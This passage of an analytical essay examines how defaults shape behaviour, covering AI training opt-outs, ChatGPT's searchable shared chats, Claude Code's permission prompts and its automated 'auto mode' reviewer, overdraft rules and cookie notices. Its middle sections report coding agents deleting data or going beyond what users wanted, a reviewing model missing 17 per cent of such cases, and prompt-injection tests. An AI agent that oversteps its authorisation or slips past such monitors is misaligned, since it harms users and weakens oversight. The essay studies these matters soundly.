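Users who are slow to opt out can therefore share a lot of data first. Suppose that 100 users would all turn training off if they noticed the setting, and that a fifth of those still sharing notice it at the end of each quarter. All 100 share for the first quarter, 80 for the second and 64 for the third. After five quarters, only 33 still have training on. By then, the company has collected 336 of the 500 quarters' worth of conversations, or 67 per cent. A survey of settings at that point would show that most users had opted out, but not how much data the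 company had already collected.

Users who want to share their data but are slow to turn on an opt-in setting can start at any time, and the delay doesn't make any of their data impossible to withdraw. The company does lose some training data in the meantime. This delay would be as harmful as a delay in opting out only if the missing data were as serious a loss as the unwanted sharing.

AI developers may still train on some conversations after a user has opted out. If the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude, under which the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's account. A person who rates one answer may not realise that the company could then train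 on everything they typed before it.

Safety work is another exception. If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may use it to improve the models that detect harmful content. OpenAI may train on certain cybersecurity sessions in its Trusted Access programme even when the account's training setting is off. These exceptions probably affect few ordinary users, though neither company reports how many conversations they involve.

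Both companies also let users keep a single conversation out of training, even if they have left training on, by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. This may be more useful than the general switch for somebody who doesn't mind sharing recipes but wants to keep a medical question private. However, the user has to think of it before starting the conversation.

### ChatGPT's discoverable chats

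An opt-in default doesn't guarantee that people understand what they are opting in to. In 2025, OpenAI briefly let ChatGPT users make shared conversations visible to search engines. The option was off until a user chose a chat to share and then ticked a box allowing search engines to find it, according to the company's statement in Search Engine Journal. A notice explained that the chat could appear in search results.

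Fast Company nevertheless found thousands of these conversations through Google. Fortune (2025) put the number at over 4,500, some of which contained highly personal information. The conversations included names, CVs and confidential work. OpenAI at first considered the label "sufficiently clear", Fortune reported, but soon withdrew the option because it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

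Users may have ticked the box by mistake, because anyone sending a conversation to a friend had to create a link and could easily have taken the box for part of that process. Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature* also notes that the explanation was in small type. Nobody has established how many of the 4,500 conversations users published by mistake. OpenAI's decision to remove the feature is the best evidence that the problem was real, since the company had at first defended the design.

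The default still limited the damage. ChatGPT had about 700 million users at the time, and many more private conversations would probably have become public if search engines had been able to find shared links unless their owners opted out. Few users opted in, but some of them did so by accident. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, 35 participants feared accidentally exposing themselves through a control for making chats private or public, and some said that its mere presence would make them less willing to confide in a chatbot.

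## Defaults for agent permissions and other risky features

People decide about organ donation once, if at all, and never experience the result, whereas someone using a coding agent may decide about permissions all day. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, and when the agent asks before each action, they can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Each prompt stops the work until the user answers it, so turning prompts off helps within minutes, while the harm it risks, such as a deleted database, is rare and may never happen.

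If an agent asks for permission by default, many users are therefore likely to turn the prompts off, since nearly all of them notice the prompts and turning them off saves effort. Far fewer are likely to change the setting if the agent acts without asking by default, because nothing reminds them that the setting exists.

### How many users turned the prompts off

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic described this default as "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Many users chose automatic approval instead. According to Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users ran about 20 per cent of their sessions with full automatic approval. People who had used the tool for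 about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent of theirs.

Anthropic interpreted the rise as trust building gradually. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also reports Anthropic's suggestion that some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, in which case the rise overstates how much individuals changed their minds.

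Users who stop approving each action may still be watching the agent. The same analysis found that new users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of its work steps and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Users have little need to interrupt when they approve every command, but once they let the agent run, they have no other way to stop it.

By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a command, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off. Almost half of the people who used Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

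Far fewer people change their data settings:

| Default | What the figure counts | Share that departed from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Website doesn't refuse AI training | Sites on Cloudflare and Squarespace | 0.2–2.1% |
| ChatGPT trains on chats | British chatbot users | 7% |
| Claude Code asks before acting | New users' sessions | About 20% |
| Claude Code asks before acting | Experienced users' sessions | Over 40% |
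| Claude Code asks before acting | Users who had ever waived a prompt | 62% |

The 62 per cent includes people who waived the prompt for a single harmless command, so it overstates how many wanted the agent to run freely. The two session figures are a better guide, and they are still several times the 7 per cent of chatbot users who had turned training off. Preferences may explain little of this gap, because the prompt itself includes a "don't ask again" option, while the training switch is in a menu that most users never open.

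The session figures also limit how large the default effect could be. If 20 per cent of new users' sessions run automatically when the default is to ask, *D* can't exceed 80 percentage points, even if nobody turns automatic approval off when it is the default. For experienced users, the limit is 60 points. Both limits are below the 83-point gap between the European donor registers.

Programmers also change other defaults when they see a reason to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 27 per cent usually kept their tool's default AI model. Most chose a model to suit the difficulty of the task. These developers were experienced, with 91 per cent using at least two agents, so the general public would probably keep the default more often.

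### Whether users read the prompts

Users who keep the default setting, where the agent asks for permission, may still not check what they approve. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly see the same request stop paying attention to it.

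A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, however. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9 per cent of commands. Anthropic contrasts the 97 per cent with how users respond to Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, which they reject 39 per cent of the time, so people don't approve everything the agent shows them. But rejecting a plan keeps the agent in planning mode and lets the user say what to change, so many of these rejections are probably requests for edits, which few people would want to make to the wording of a routine command.

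The 39 per cent also doesn't show that people judge plans independently. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were defensible, so these choices weren't mistakes, but the specialists' review added little to what the agent had supplied.

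Developers' accounts support the idea that many prompts get little attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

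In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully checked the agent's code (61 per cent) than among the others (67 per cent). Reviewing actions and checking code catch different problems, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

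Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approvals either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. A warning campaign might therefore do little to make the old default work better, though a survey can't show its effect.

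People review some permission requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Wu and colleagues found that 36 per cent of developers often approved internet or external access without close review, but only 21 per cent did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. An average across all prompts, most of them routine, will therefore understate how closely people look at the ones that matter. However, both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits, and people are more likely to understate their carelessness than to overstate it.

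One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people supervising a simulated day of agent actions. Some participants reviewed each action themselves, some left the review to an AI model, and others wrote standing rules about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped fewer actions that went beyond the task than either alternative did. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the task, and a person explicitly approved most of the excessive actions. The problem is therefore not limited to Anthropic's product or to programmers.

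Prompts can also be too unclear to help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the effect on their files clear. These counts don't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without a report.

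### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic addressed approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Some actions skip the review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. For the rest, the second model checks the user's messages and the agent's proposed action to judge whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If it blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

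Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an optional preview for one business plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the individual plans, Pro and Max, and on the Team plan for smaller organisations. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

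That extra time was short. By 28 September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the general default. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* confirms that it is now the starting mode on every plan and provider for people who use the agent in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health information law, still start in Manual mode, as do automated runs with no mode set. In those runs, the agent can't take an action that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance.

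On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. Anthropic's evidence for the switch comes only from Claude Code. Programmers can often undo an agent's edits by returning to an earlier version of the code, but users can't take back an email their agent has sent. The tests may therefore be a poor guide to how well the default suits users of the other apps.

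### How Anthropic tested it

For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though the command would never run. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

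Anthropic reported how often each reviewer caught a command that the other missed, which makes it possible to work out the full set of results:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a person and auto mode had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone. In this test, adding a human prompt to the automated check would therefore have meant more interruptions and almost no extra protection.

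The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this fall, but careless testers could also account for part of it if they went through prompts faster from the start and so were more likely to reach 50.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, but probably also has more on their mind. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more alert, but they didn't know the study was about permission prompts. It is hard to say whether these differences raised or lowered the share of dangerous commands they caught. Real users would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers to match auto mode, so auto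 mode probably still catches more than the average user, even if 13.6 per cent is too low an estimate for real users.

Commands that are "clearly dangerous" may also have been easy for auto mode to catch. Before the switch, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Like a donor's relatives, the model has to infer consent from incomplete evidence, not just check for danger.

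Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own mode, and those who had found and turned on auto mode may have been more skilled. The comparison also leaves out how often sessions of each kind were flagged. If auto mode sessions had been flagged three times as often, they would have caused more serious harm per session overall (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, compared with 6.3).

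An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested how well several agents resisted prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether auto mode is a better default than asking for permission.

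All these studies come from the company that made the switch or from firms it hired, and no independent team appears to have repeated the main experiment. They also compare two ways of reviewing actions, whereas changing the default changes which users get each kind of review. Anthropic moved users to a new default and a new safeguard at the same time, so a later fall in accidents wouldn't show how much the default contributed. The same problem makes it hard to credit Spain's donation rate to its opt-out law.

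### Which users the new default moves

The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a permission mode. Anyone who had set a different mode keeps it, although Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch. A quarter of sessions in June started with no checks, and most sessions like these would still start that way unless users agreed to switch, even though these users have the most to gain from an automated reviewer.

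By a rough calculation, the one-time question could raise the share of dangerous commands caught by up to 22 percentage points. Suppose that a quarter of sessions have no checks, that the rest ask the user, and that users and auto mode catch dangerous commands at the rates in the experiment, 13.6 and 89 per cent. Before the switch, users would catch about 10 per cent of all dangerous commands (0.75 × 13.6). Moving every session that asks the user to auto mode would raise that to about 67 per cent (0.75 × 89), and moving the remaining quarter as well would raise it to 89 per cent. Anthropic hasn't published how people answered the question.

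Careful reviewers may lose protection, and Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every action by hand. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4 per cent of respondents refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. Such people had no reason to change the old default, because it already did what they wanted. In Anthropic's records, they would look the same as users who had never thought about the setting, and the new default moved both groups.

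Claude Code shows these users a notice when a session first starts in auto mode, and they can press Shift+Tab to return to Manual. Switching takes very little effort in either direction, but users see more reminders of the other mode in Manual, where many prompts include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. In auto mode, a terminal user sees the notice once, and after that only a label in the status bar shows which mode is on.

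Some users have criticised the change for this reason. Vonk had already chosen auto mode and accepted responsibility for what went wrong, but pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also covers everyone who never thought about it. Ganglani argued in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (2026) that the extension to all plans had weakened teams' safety without anyone's approval, and that almost nobody had noticed.

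Ganglani probably overstates the secrecy, since Anthropic announced in August that it planned to extend the default to business customers. The point about teams is stronger, because the programmer who sees the notice may not be the person responsible for the company's security, and if an administrator has set no policy, each programmer's session follows the new default. Whether this makes a team less safe depends on how carefully its members were reading the prompts, which few companies will have measured.

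Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the share of users who stayed in auto mode after the switch, so *o* is unknown and nobody outside the company can calculate *D*. There is better evidence that the default changed how people work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Pass-through from setting to behaviour is therefore high, as expected for a setting that applies to every action.

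The customers Vorwerck interviewed use auto mode for some actions and not others. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of it when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. One at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. At Garner Health, the platform engineering manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Suppliers choose which customer stories to publish, so these three may be unusually careful. If many users work this way, a count of people who "kept the default" would miss most of the decisions they make.

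Retention would be a less useful measure than how often users switch back to Manual before risky work, or after the reviewing model has allowed something they didn't want.

### Microsoft Recall and Meta's image tool

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saves screenshots every few seconds so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new range of computers. Security researchers objected that anyone who broke into such a computer would find a detailed record of its owner's activity. In June 2024, before the planned release, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and then postponed it. When Recall reached the general public in April 2025, it was still off by default.

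Because Microsoft reversed the default before release, ordinary users never had Recall on by default. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how many people have turned it on, so both uptake figures needed for *D* are missing. Microsoft planned to offer the choice during the setup of a new computer, so a high opt-in rate might partly reflect how many people it asked.

Meta's reversal came after launch. On 7 July 2026, the company released an image generator called Muse Image, which let people put someone else in an AI-generated picture by tagging that person's Instagram account. It worked with any adult's public account, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Meta didn't notify the people whose accounts were used. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) reported that the permission was on by default and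 that account holders who objected had to turn it off in Instagram's "Sharing and Reuse" settings.

This default is almost the reverse of a permission prompt. The person who makes the picture benefits, while the person in it gets nothing and isn't prompted to notice the setting. The switching model would predict very few opt-outs without publicity, however strongly people objected. The publicity came from outside the app. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, urged its members to opt out, as Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* reports, and talent agencies also raised concerns.

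Meta removed the tagging feature on 10 July, three days after launch, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). The company said the feature had "missed the mark", in a statement quoted in Complex's *meta removes instagram ai feature*. Meta doesn't seem to have reported how many people opted out or how many images users made. Organised groups with a direct interest in their members' likenesses forced Meta to act before most account holders could have known about the feature.

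Straight Arrow's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature* reports that Instagram's broader AI remix tool remained active after Meta withdrew a tagging feature. Public accounts were still enrolled in the remix tool unless their owners opted out.

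## Suppliers that gain from one setting, and the rules that bind them

An AI supplier that trains on conversations gains from every user who shares them, whereas a health ministry earns nothing when a particular person registers as a donor. The supplier also designs the screen where users decide, chooses when to show it and can test which wording gets more people to agree. If a law or public outcry makes the supplier turn sharing off by default, it still has a reason to persuade users to turn sharing back on.

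### How a supplier can weaken a protective default

Researchers use the term "dark patterns" for designs that trick or pressure people into a choice. *Cookiescanner* (2023) lists five strategies behind them: nagging, obstruction (making one option harder to reach), sneaking (hiding information), interface interference (highlighting one option or hiding another) and forced action (making people do something before they can go on).

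Nagging works because the prompts usually stop once a user says yes but continue after a no. Suppose a user whose data sharing is off has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing each time the app asks. After 20 prompts, the chance of their having agreed at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The share of real users who agree would be lower, because users differ and those who firmly object will refuse every time. But the settings page will show only the final yes, not the earlier refusals.

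A supplier can also tie the setting to something users want. In 2023, the switch that kept new ChatGPT conversations out of training also turned off the user's chat history. Users who wanted the history therefore had a reason to leave training on, even if they objected to sharing their conversations. OpenAI later separated the two settings.

Not every prompt is manipulative, since some people would change a setting if they knew about it. Prompts become a problem when a supplier reminds users about sharing only while it is off. This raises *i*, the fraction who join, without raising *o*, the fraction who leave, so more people end up sharing under either default.

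### The American overdraft rule

Willis (2013) argues in *When Nudges Fail* that a default meant to protect consumers is likely to fail when a motivated company opposes it. Her main example is the overdraft rule for American bank accounts.

When a customer tries to pay by debit card without enough money in the account, the bank can refuse the payment at no charge, or it can pay and charge a fee. Before 2010, many banks paid automatically. Willis cites an estimate that customers spent $20 billion in 2009 on fees for overdrafts at cash machines and on debit cards. *Frequent Overdrafters*, a later study of several large banks, found that 9 per cent of accounts paid 79 per cent of all fees for overdrafts and refused payments.

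In 2010, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred banks from charging these fees unless the customer had opted in. It expected most people to keep the new default and cited the research on automatic pension enrolment. To stop banks from getting round the rule, it required customers to opt in by a definite step, such as ticking a box or telling a member of staff. Banks had to explain the fees in a separate notice and give customers who declined the same account terms as everyone else. The rule did not apply to cheques and recurring payments, which banks could still cover for a fee without asking.

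Willis describes how banks then removed the usual reasons people keep a default. They made opting in almost effortless, with stamped reply cards and a button on the cash machine. They placed staff beside the machines and telephoned customers who often overdrew. New customers had to tick yes or no to open an account, and some online customers had to answer before they could reach their accounts, so an active choice replaced the default for these people. In one survey, almost half of those who had opted in said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

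If customers opted in, some banks offered them until the end of the day to cover a payment before a fee applied. Willis considers this a breach of the equal-terms rule. Other banks used loss aversion, because the overdraft rule let them seek consent before it took effect, while customers still had coverage. One bank wrote "Don't lose your ATM & Debit Card Overdraft Protection". A bank employee said customers almost always agreed when told that opting in would keep their account exactly as it was.

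Many customers misunderstood what they were agreeing to. Sixty per cent of those who had opted in said they did so partly to avoid a fee for refused card payments, although no such fee existed. Nearly two thirds wanted to avoid bouncing cheques, which the rule didn't affect. Pew Charitable Trusts (2014) found that 52 per cent of people who had overdrawn by card did not believe they had opted in. *Overdraft Does Not Meet the Needs of Most Consumers* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2017) reported that nearly 70 per cent of those who had paid a debit card overdraft fee did not know they could have such payments declined free of charge.

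Some of these people had probably forgotten ticking a box, while others may never have given the bank their agreement. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published guidance against "phantom opt-ins", in which it said banks claimed to have customers' consent without proof. The agency withdrew the guidance in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry for CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-05* (2024).

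### Who opted in to overdraft fees

Most accounts stayed on the default. CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) found that 16.1 per cent of accounts at the large banks it examined had opted in by the end of 2011. The rate was higher, at 22.3 per cent, among accounts opened that year, probably because staff could ask for an answer while opening the account. At some banks, it passed 50 per cent for new accounts in 2012. A trade association of community banks reported a rate of about 60 per cent among members that offered the service.

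The study also grouped accounts by how often the customer had overdrawn or had a payment refused in the first half of 2010, just before the rule took effect. The last two columns show how the average account's fees changed in the second half of the year.

| Overdrafts and refused payments | Share of accounts | Opted in by end of 2010 | Change in fees, opted in | Change in fees, kept the default |
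|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | not reported | not reported |
| 1–3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4–10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |

The default therefore had the least effect on the people it was mainly meant to protect. If every account had been in the scheme under the old rule, the default effect *D* would have been about 85 percentage points across all accounts but only 55 points among the heaviest overdrafters.

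Willis concludes that the rule "dramatically failed" to help frequent overdrafters. That seems too strong, because 55 per cent of the heaviest overdrafters kept the default and their fees fell by $453 on average in six months. Fees also fell by $107 among those who opted in, partly because an unusually bad half-year tends to be followed by a better one. The difference of about $350 is a better estimate of what the default saved. The CFPB warns that even this may be too high if customers who expected to overdraw again were more likely to opt in. A later CFPB study put the extra cost of opting in at almost $450 for people who frequently tried to overdraw.

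Frequent overdrafters may also have opted in because they valued the service, but that doesn't easily explain the differences between banks. At the two banks with the highest rates, 66 per cent of the heaviest overdrafters opted in, compared with 16 per cent at the two with the lowest. The banks' customers may have differed in other ways, but such a large gap among people with similar overdraft histories suggests that what the banks did mattered a great deal.

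Willis names four conditions under which a protective default tends to fail: a company opposes it strongly enough to spend money on undoing it, the company has access to the consumer, the decision is confusing, and consumers have no clear preference. Confusion and weak preferences usually make people keep a default, as in pension plans, where employers and providers rarely want to persuade anyone to leave. But they also make people easier to persuade when a company does want them to leave. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), in *Rethinking Nudge*, similarly argue that when a choice is hard to understand, people may leave a default without knowing what they are giving up.

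Donor registration meets at most the last two conditions, since no company profits from talking people out of their recorded status. Data sharing with an AI supplier can meet all four. One user's chats are worth much less to the supplier than the several hundred dollars a year a bank can earn in fees from one customer, so the supplier is unlikely to phone anyone. But it can show every user a prompt inside the app at almost no cost.

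### Experiments on cookie notices

Websites face a similar problem in Europe, where they must ask visitors for permission before tracking them. Their consent notices are the closest thing to a field test of how a company's design affects consent to data collection.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, randomly showed different cookie notices to more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. One notice had a box for each category of cookie. Among the people who responded to it, 83.55 per cent accepted all the categories when every box started ticked, compared with 0.16 per cent when the boxes started empty. *D* is therefore 83 points, the same as the gap between the European donor registers.

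The match is a coincidence, and the figure leaves out everyone who ignored the notice. Among all visitors, about 30 per cent of mobile users and 10 per cent of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were pre-ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent when the boxes were empty. This puts *D* between 10 and 30 points. Most visitors stayed on the site for less than ten seconds and had little reason to consider the question, whereas a chatbot can require users to answer before they continue.

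Utz and colleagues checked their result against records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to websites. Across about 2,000 sites, 98.8 per cent of visitors who responded accepted when the boxes were already ticked, and 5.6 per cent did when they weren't. Websites chose their own design, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment, but it shows that the effect was not limited to the German shop.

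A company can raise consent rates without changing the default. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, installed a browser extension for 40 volunteers in the United States that added consent notices to the websites they visited. Some notices had "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the first page, and others had only "accept all", with the option to refuse one click further away. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting detailed choices about purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

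The forty participants, mostly students and graduates, are too few to give a precise estimate for the public. But each answered dozens of notices during ordinary browsing, and in 93 per cent of cases they never went beyond the first page, which explains why one click matters so much. Utz and colleagues found another reason people accept. Of the 94 visitors who said what they thought would happen if they declined, 28 expected to lose access to the site. A supplier benefits from that belief even if it did nothing to create it.

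Companies have used these designs widely. Nouwens and colleagues examined the notices on 680 popular British websites in 2019 and found that half had no "reject all" button and that 56 per cent had optional boxes already ticked. Only 11.8 per cent met three basic requirements of European law: a clear act of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Regulators have since acted against some of the largest companies. *Cookiescanner* mentions a €150 million fine for Google, whose notice hid the option to refuse behind another button.

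### Apple's tracking prompt

Since 2021, Apple has made iPhone apps ask before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. The developer can write a sentence explaining why it wants the data and can show its own screen first. But the question appears in Apple's window, with Apple's wording on the two buttons. The app is not allowed to ask again after a refusal or withhold features from people who refuse.

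In an early estimate from May 2021, the analytics company Flurry reported that about 4 per cent of American users allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, put the rate at roughly 40 per cent among people worldwide who had seen the prompt. The companies counted different groups of people in different apps, so the true rate for a typical prompt is uncertain. Even the higher figure is well below the 84 per cent who accepted pre-ticked cookies on the German website.

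App developers wanted consent as much as the websites did, so their motives don't explain the difference. Apple had taken away most of their control over the question, which weakens the second of Willis's conditions, a company's access to the consumer. An operating system could do the same for AI features, for example by using a standard window to ask whether an agent may open personal folders, as recent test versions of Windows do. But the system's owner also has interests. In 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple over how it had applied the prompt, which required more steps for other companies' apps than for Apple's own.

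### Whether the risk of losing customers is enough

Suppliers could reply to Willis that a company that tricks people into sharing data may lose their trust and then their business, so its long-term interest should deter it from doing so. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all withdrew or changed features after criticism.

Those features harmed people who could be identified, or threatened to. Journalists could show a private conversation in Google's results or an AI picture of somebody who had never agreed to it. Training on chats seldom produces such an example, because it is hard to trace a model's answer to one person's conversation. Anthropic went ahead with its 2025 change to an opt-out default despite press coverage, and OpenAI has kept training on by default for personal accounts. Neither fact shows how many people left or stayed away, but any loss was too small to make the companies change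 course.

Competition may not help, as the banks show. According to internal bank documents cited by Willis, customers who pay overdraft fees don't expect to overdraw, so they don't look for an account with lower fees. In a 2012 survey, 90 per cent of people who had paid such a fee said they had overdrawn by mistake. Similarly, someone who expects no harm from sharing their chats has no reason to choose a chatbot by its privacy settings.

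The suppliers' reply has better support among business customers. By default, the main AI companies do not train on data from organisations, which have lawyers to read the contract and can move a large account elsewhere. Some banks also held back. In one survey of community banks, 41 per cent said they refused card payments when the account was short of money, although they could have earned fees by asking customers to opt in to overdrafts. Reputation therefore seems to restrain some companies, particularly when the customer is well informed, but it is a poor substitute for rules where individuals can't see what a setting does.

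### What European law says about defaults

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of agreement, made by a statement or a clear positive act, so silence doesn't count. It also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this definition to a default in its Planet49 ruling of October 2019. Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box for consent to advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who does nothing has read the text or even seen the box. People raise the same objection to presumed consent for organ donation.

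Article 25 regulates defaults even where a company doesn't rely on consent. It requires companies to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. Utz and colleagues suggest that many advertising businesses could not survive if regulators enforced this strictly, because almost nobody in their experiment turned tracking on unprompted. For AI, much depends on how a company defines the purpose. Training on conversations is not necessary for answering a user's question, but if improving the model counts as a separate purpose, the company can argue that the conversations are necessary for that.

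These rules still allow some opt-out defaults, because consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company can instead rely on "legitimate interest" if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and shows that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh its own. It may then start processing the data without asking people, though they can object. This can have the same effect as a pre-ticked box, even though a pre-ticked box doesn't count as valid consent.

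European law has also begun to cover the design of consent requests. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) notes that the Digital Services Act, a newer EU law on online platforms, expressly restricts dark patterns. It also cites a study of 300 news websites, 297 of which used such patterns in their consent notices, so the GDPR's definition of consent had not been enough to change how most sites asked for it.

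### Meta's training on European posts

Meta argued that it had a legitimate interest in using adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram to develop AI. It paused its first plan in June 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises the company for the EU. That December, the European Data Protection Board advised that legitimate interest could justify developing an AI model, depending on the case.

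In April 2025, Meta announced that it would go ahead, and it began training on 27 May, after telling users and offering them a form to object. The Irish authority did not stop it, and said that Meta had improved its notices, made the form easier to use and given people more time. On 23 May, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected a German consumer organisation's request for an emergency ban. The court found, after a preliminary review, that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private. Because these were emergency proceedings, the ruling did not settle the legal question for good, and it bound only the parties.

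The law gave Europeans a way to refuse, whereas *User Privacy and Large Language Models* found no clear opt-out for Meta's American chatbot users. But if Europeans respond like the British chatbot users who could turn off training, only about 7 per cent will refuse. The opt-out form also does less for people who have no account but appear in someone else's photo or comment, since they would first have to find out that Meta holds their data.

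In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that legitimate interest can cover the development and operation of AI, and to give people an unconditional right to object. This would keep Meta's opt-out default in place and make its legal position more certain, but would not by itself make people more likely to see the objection form.

### Copyright and refusals set by a platform

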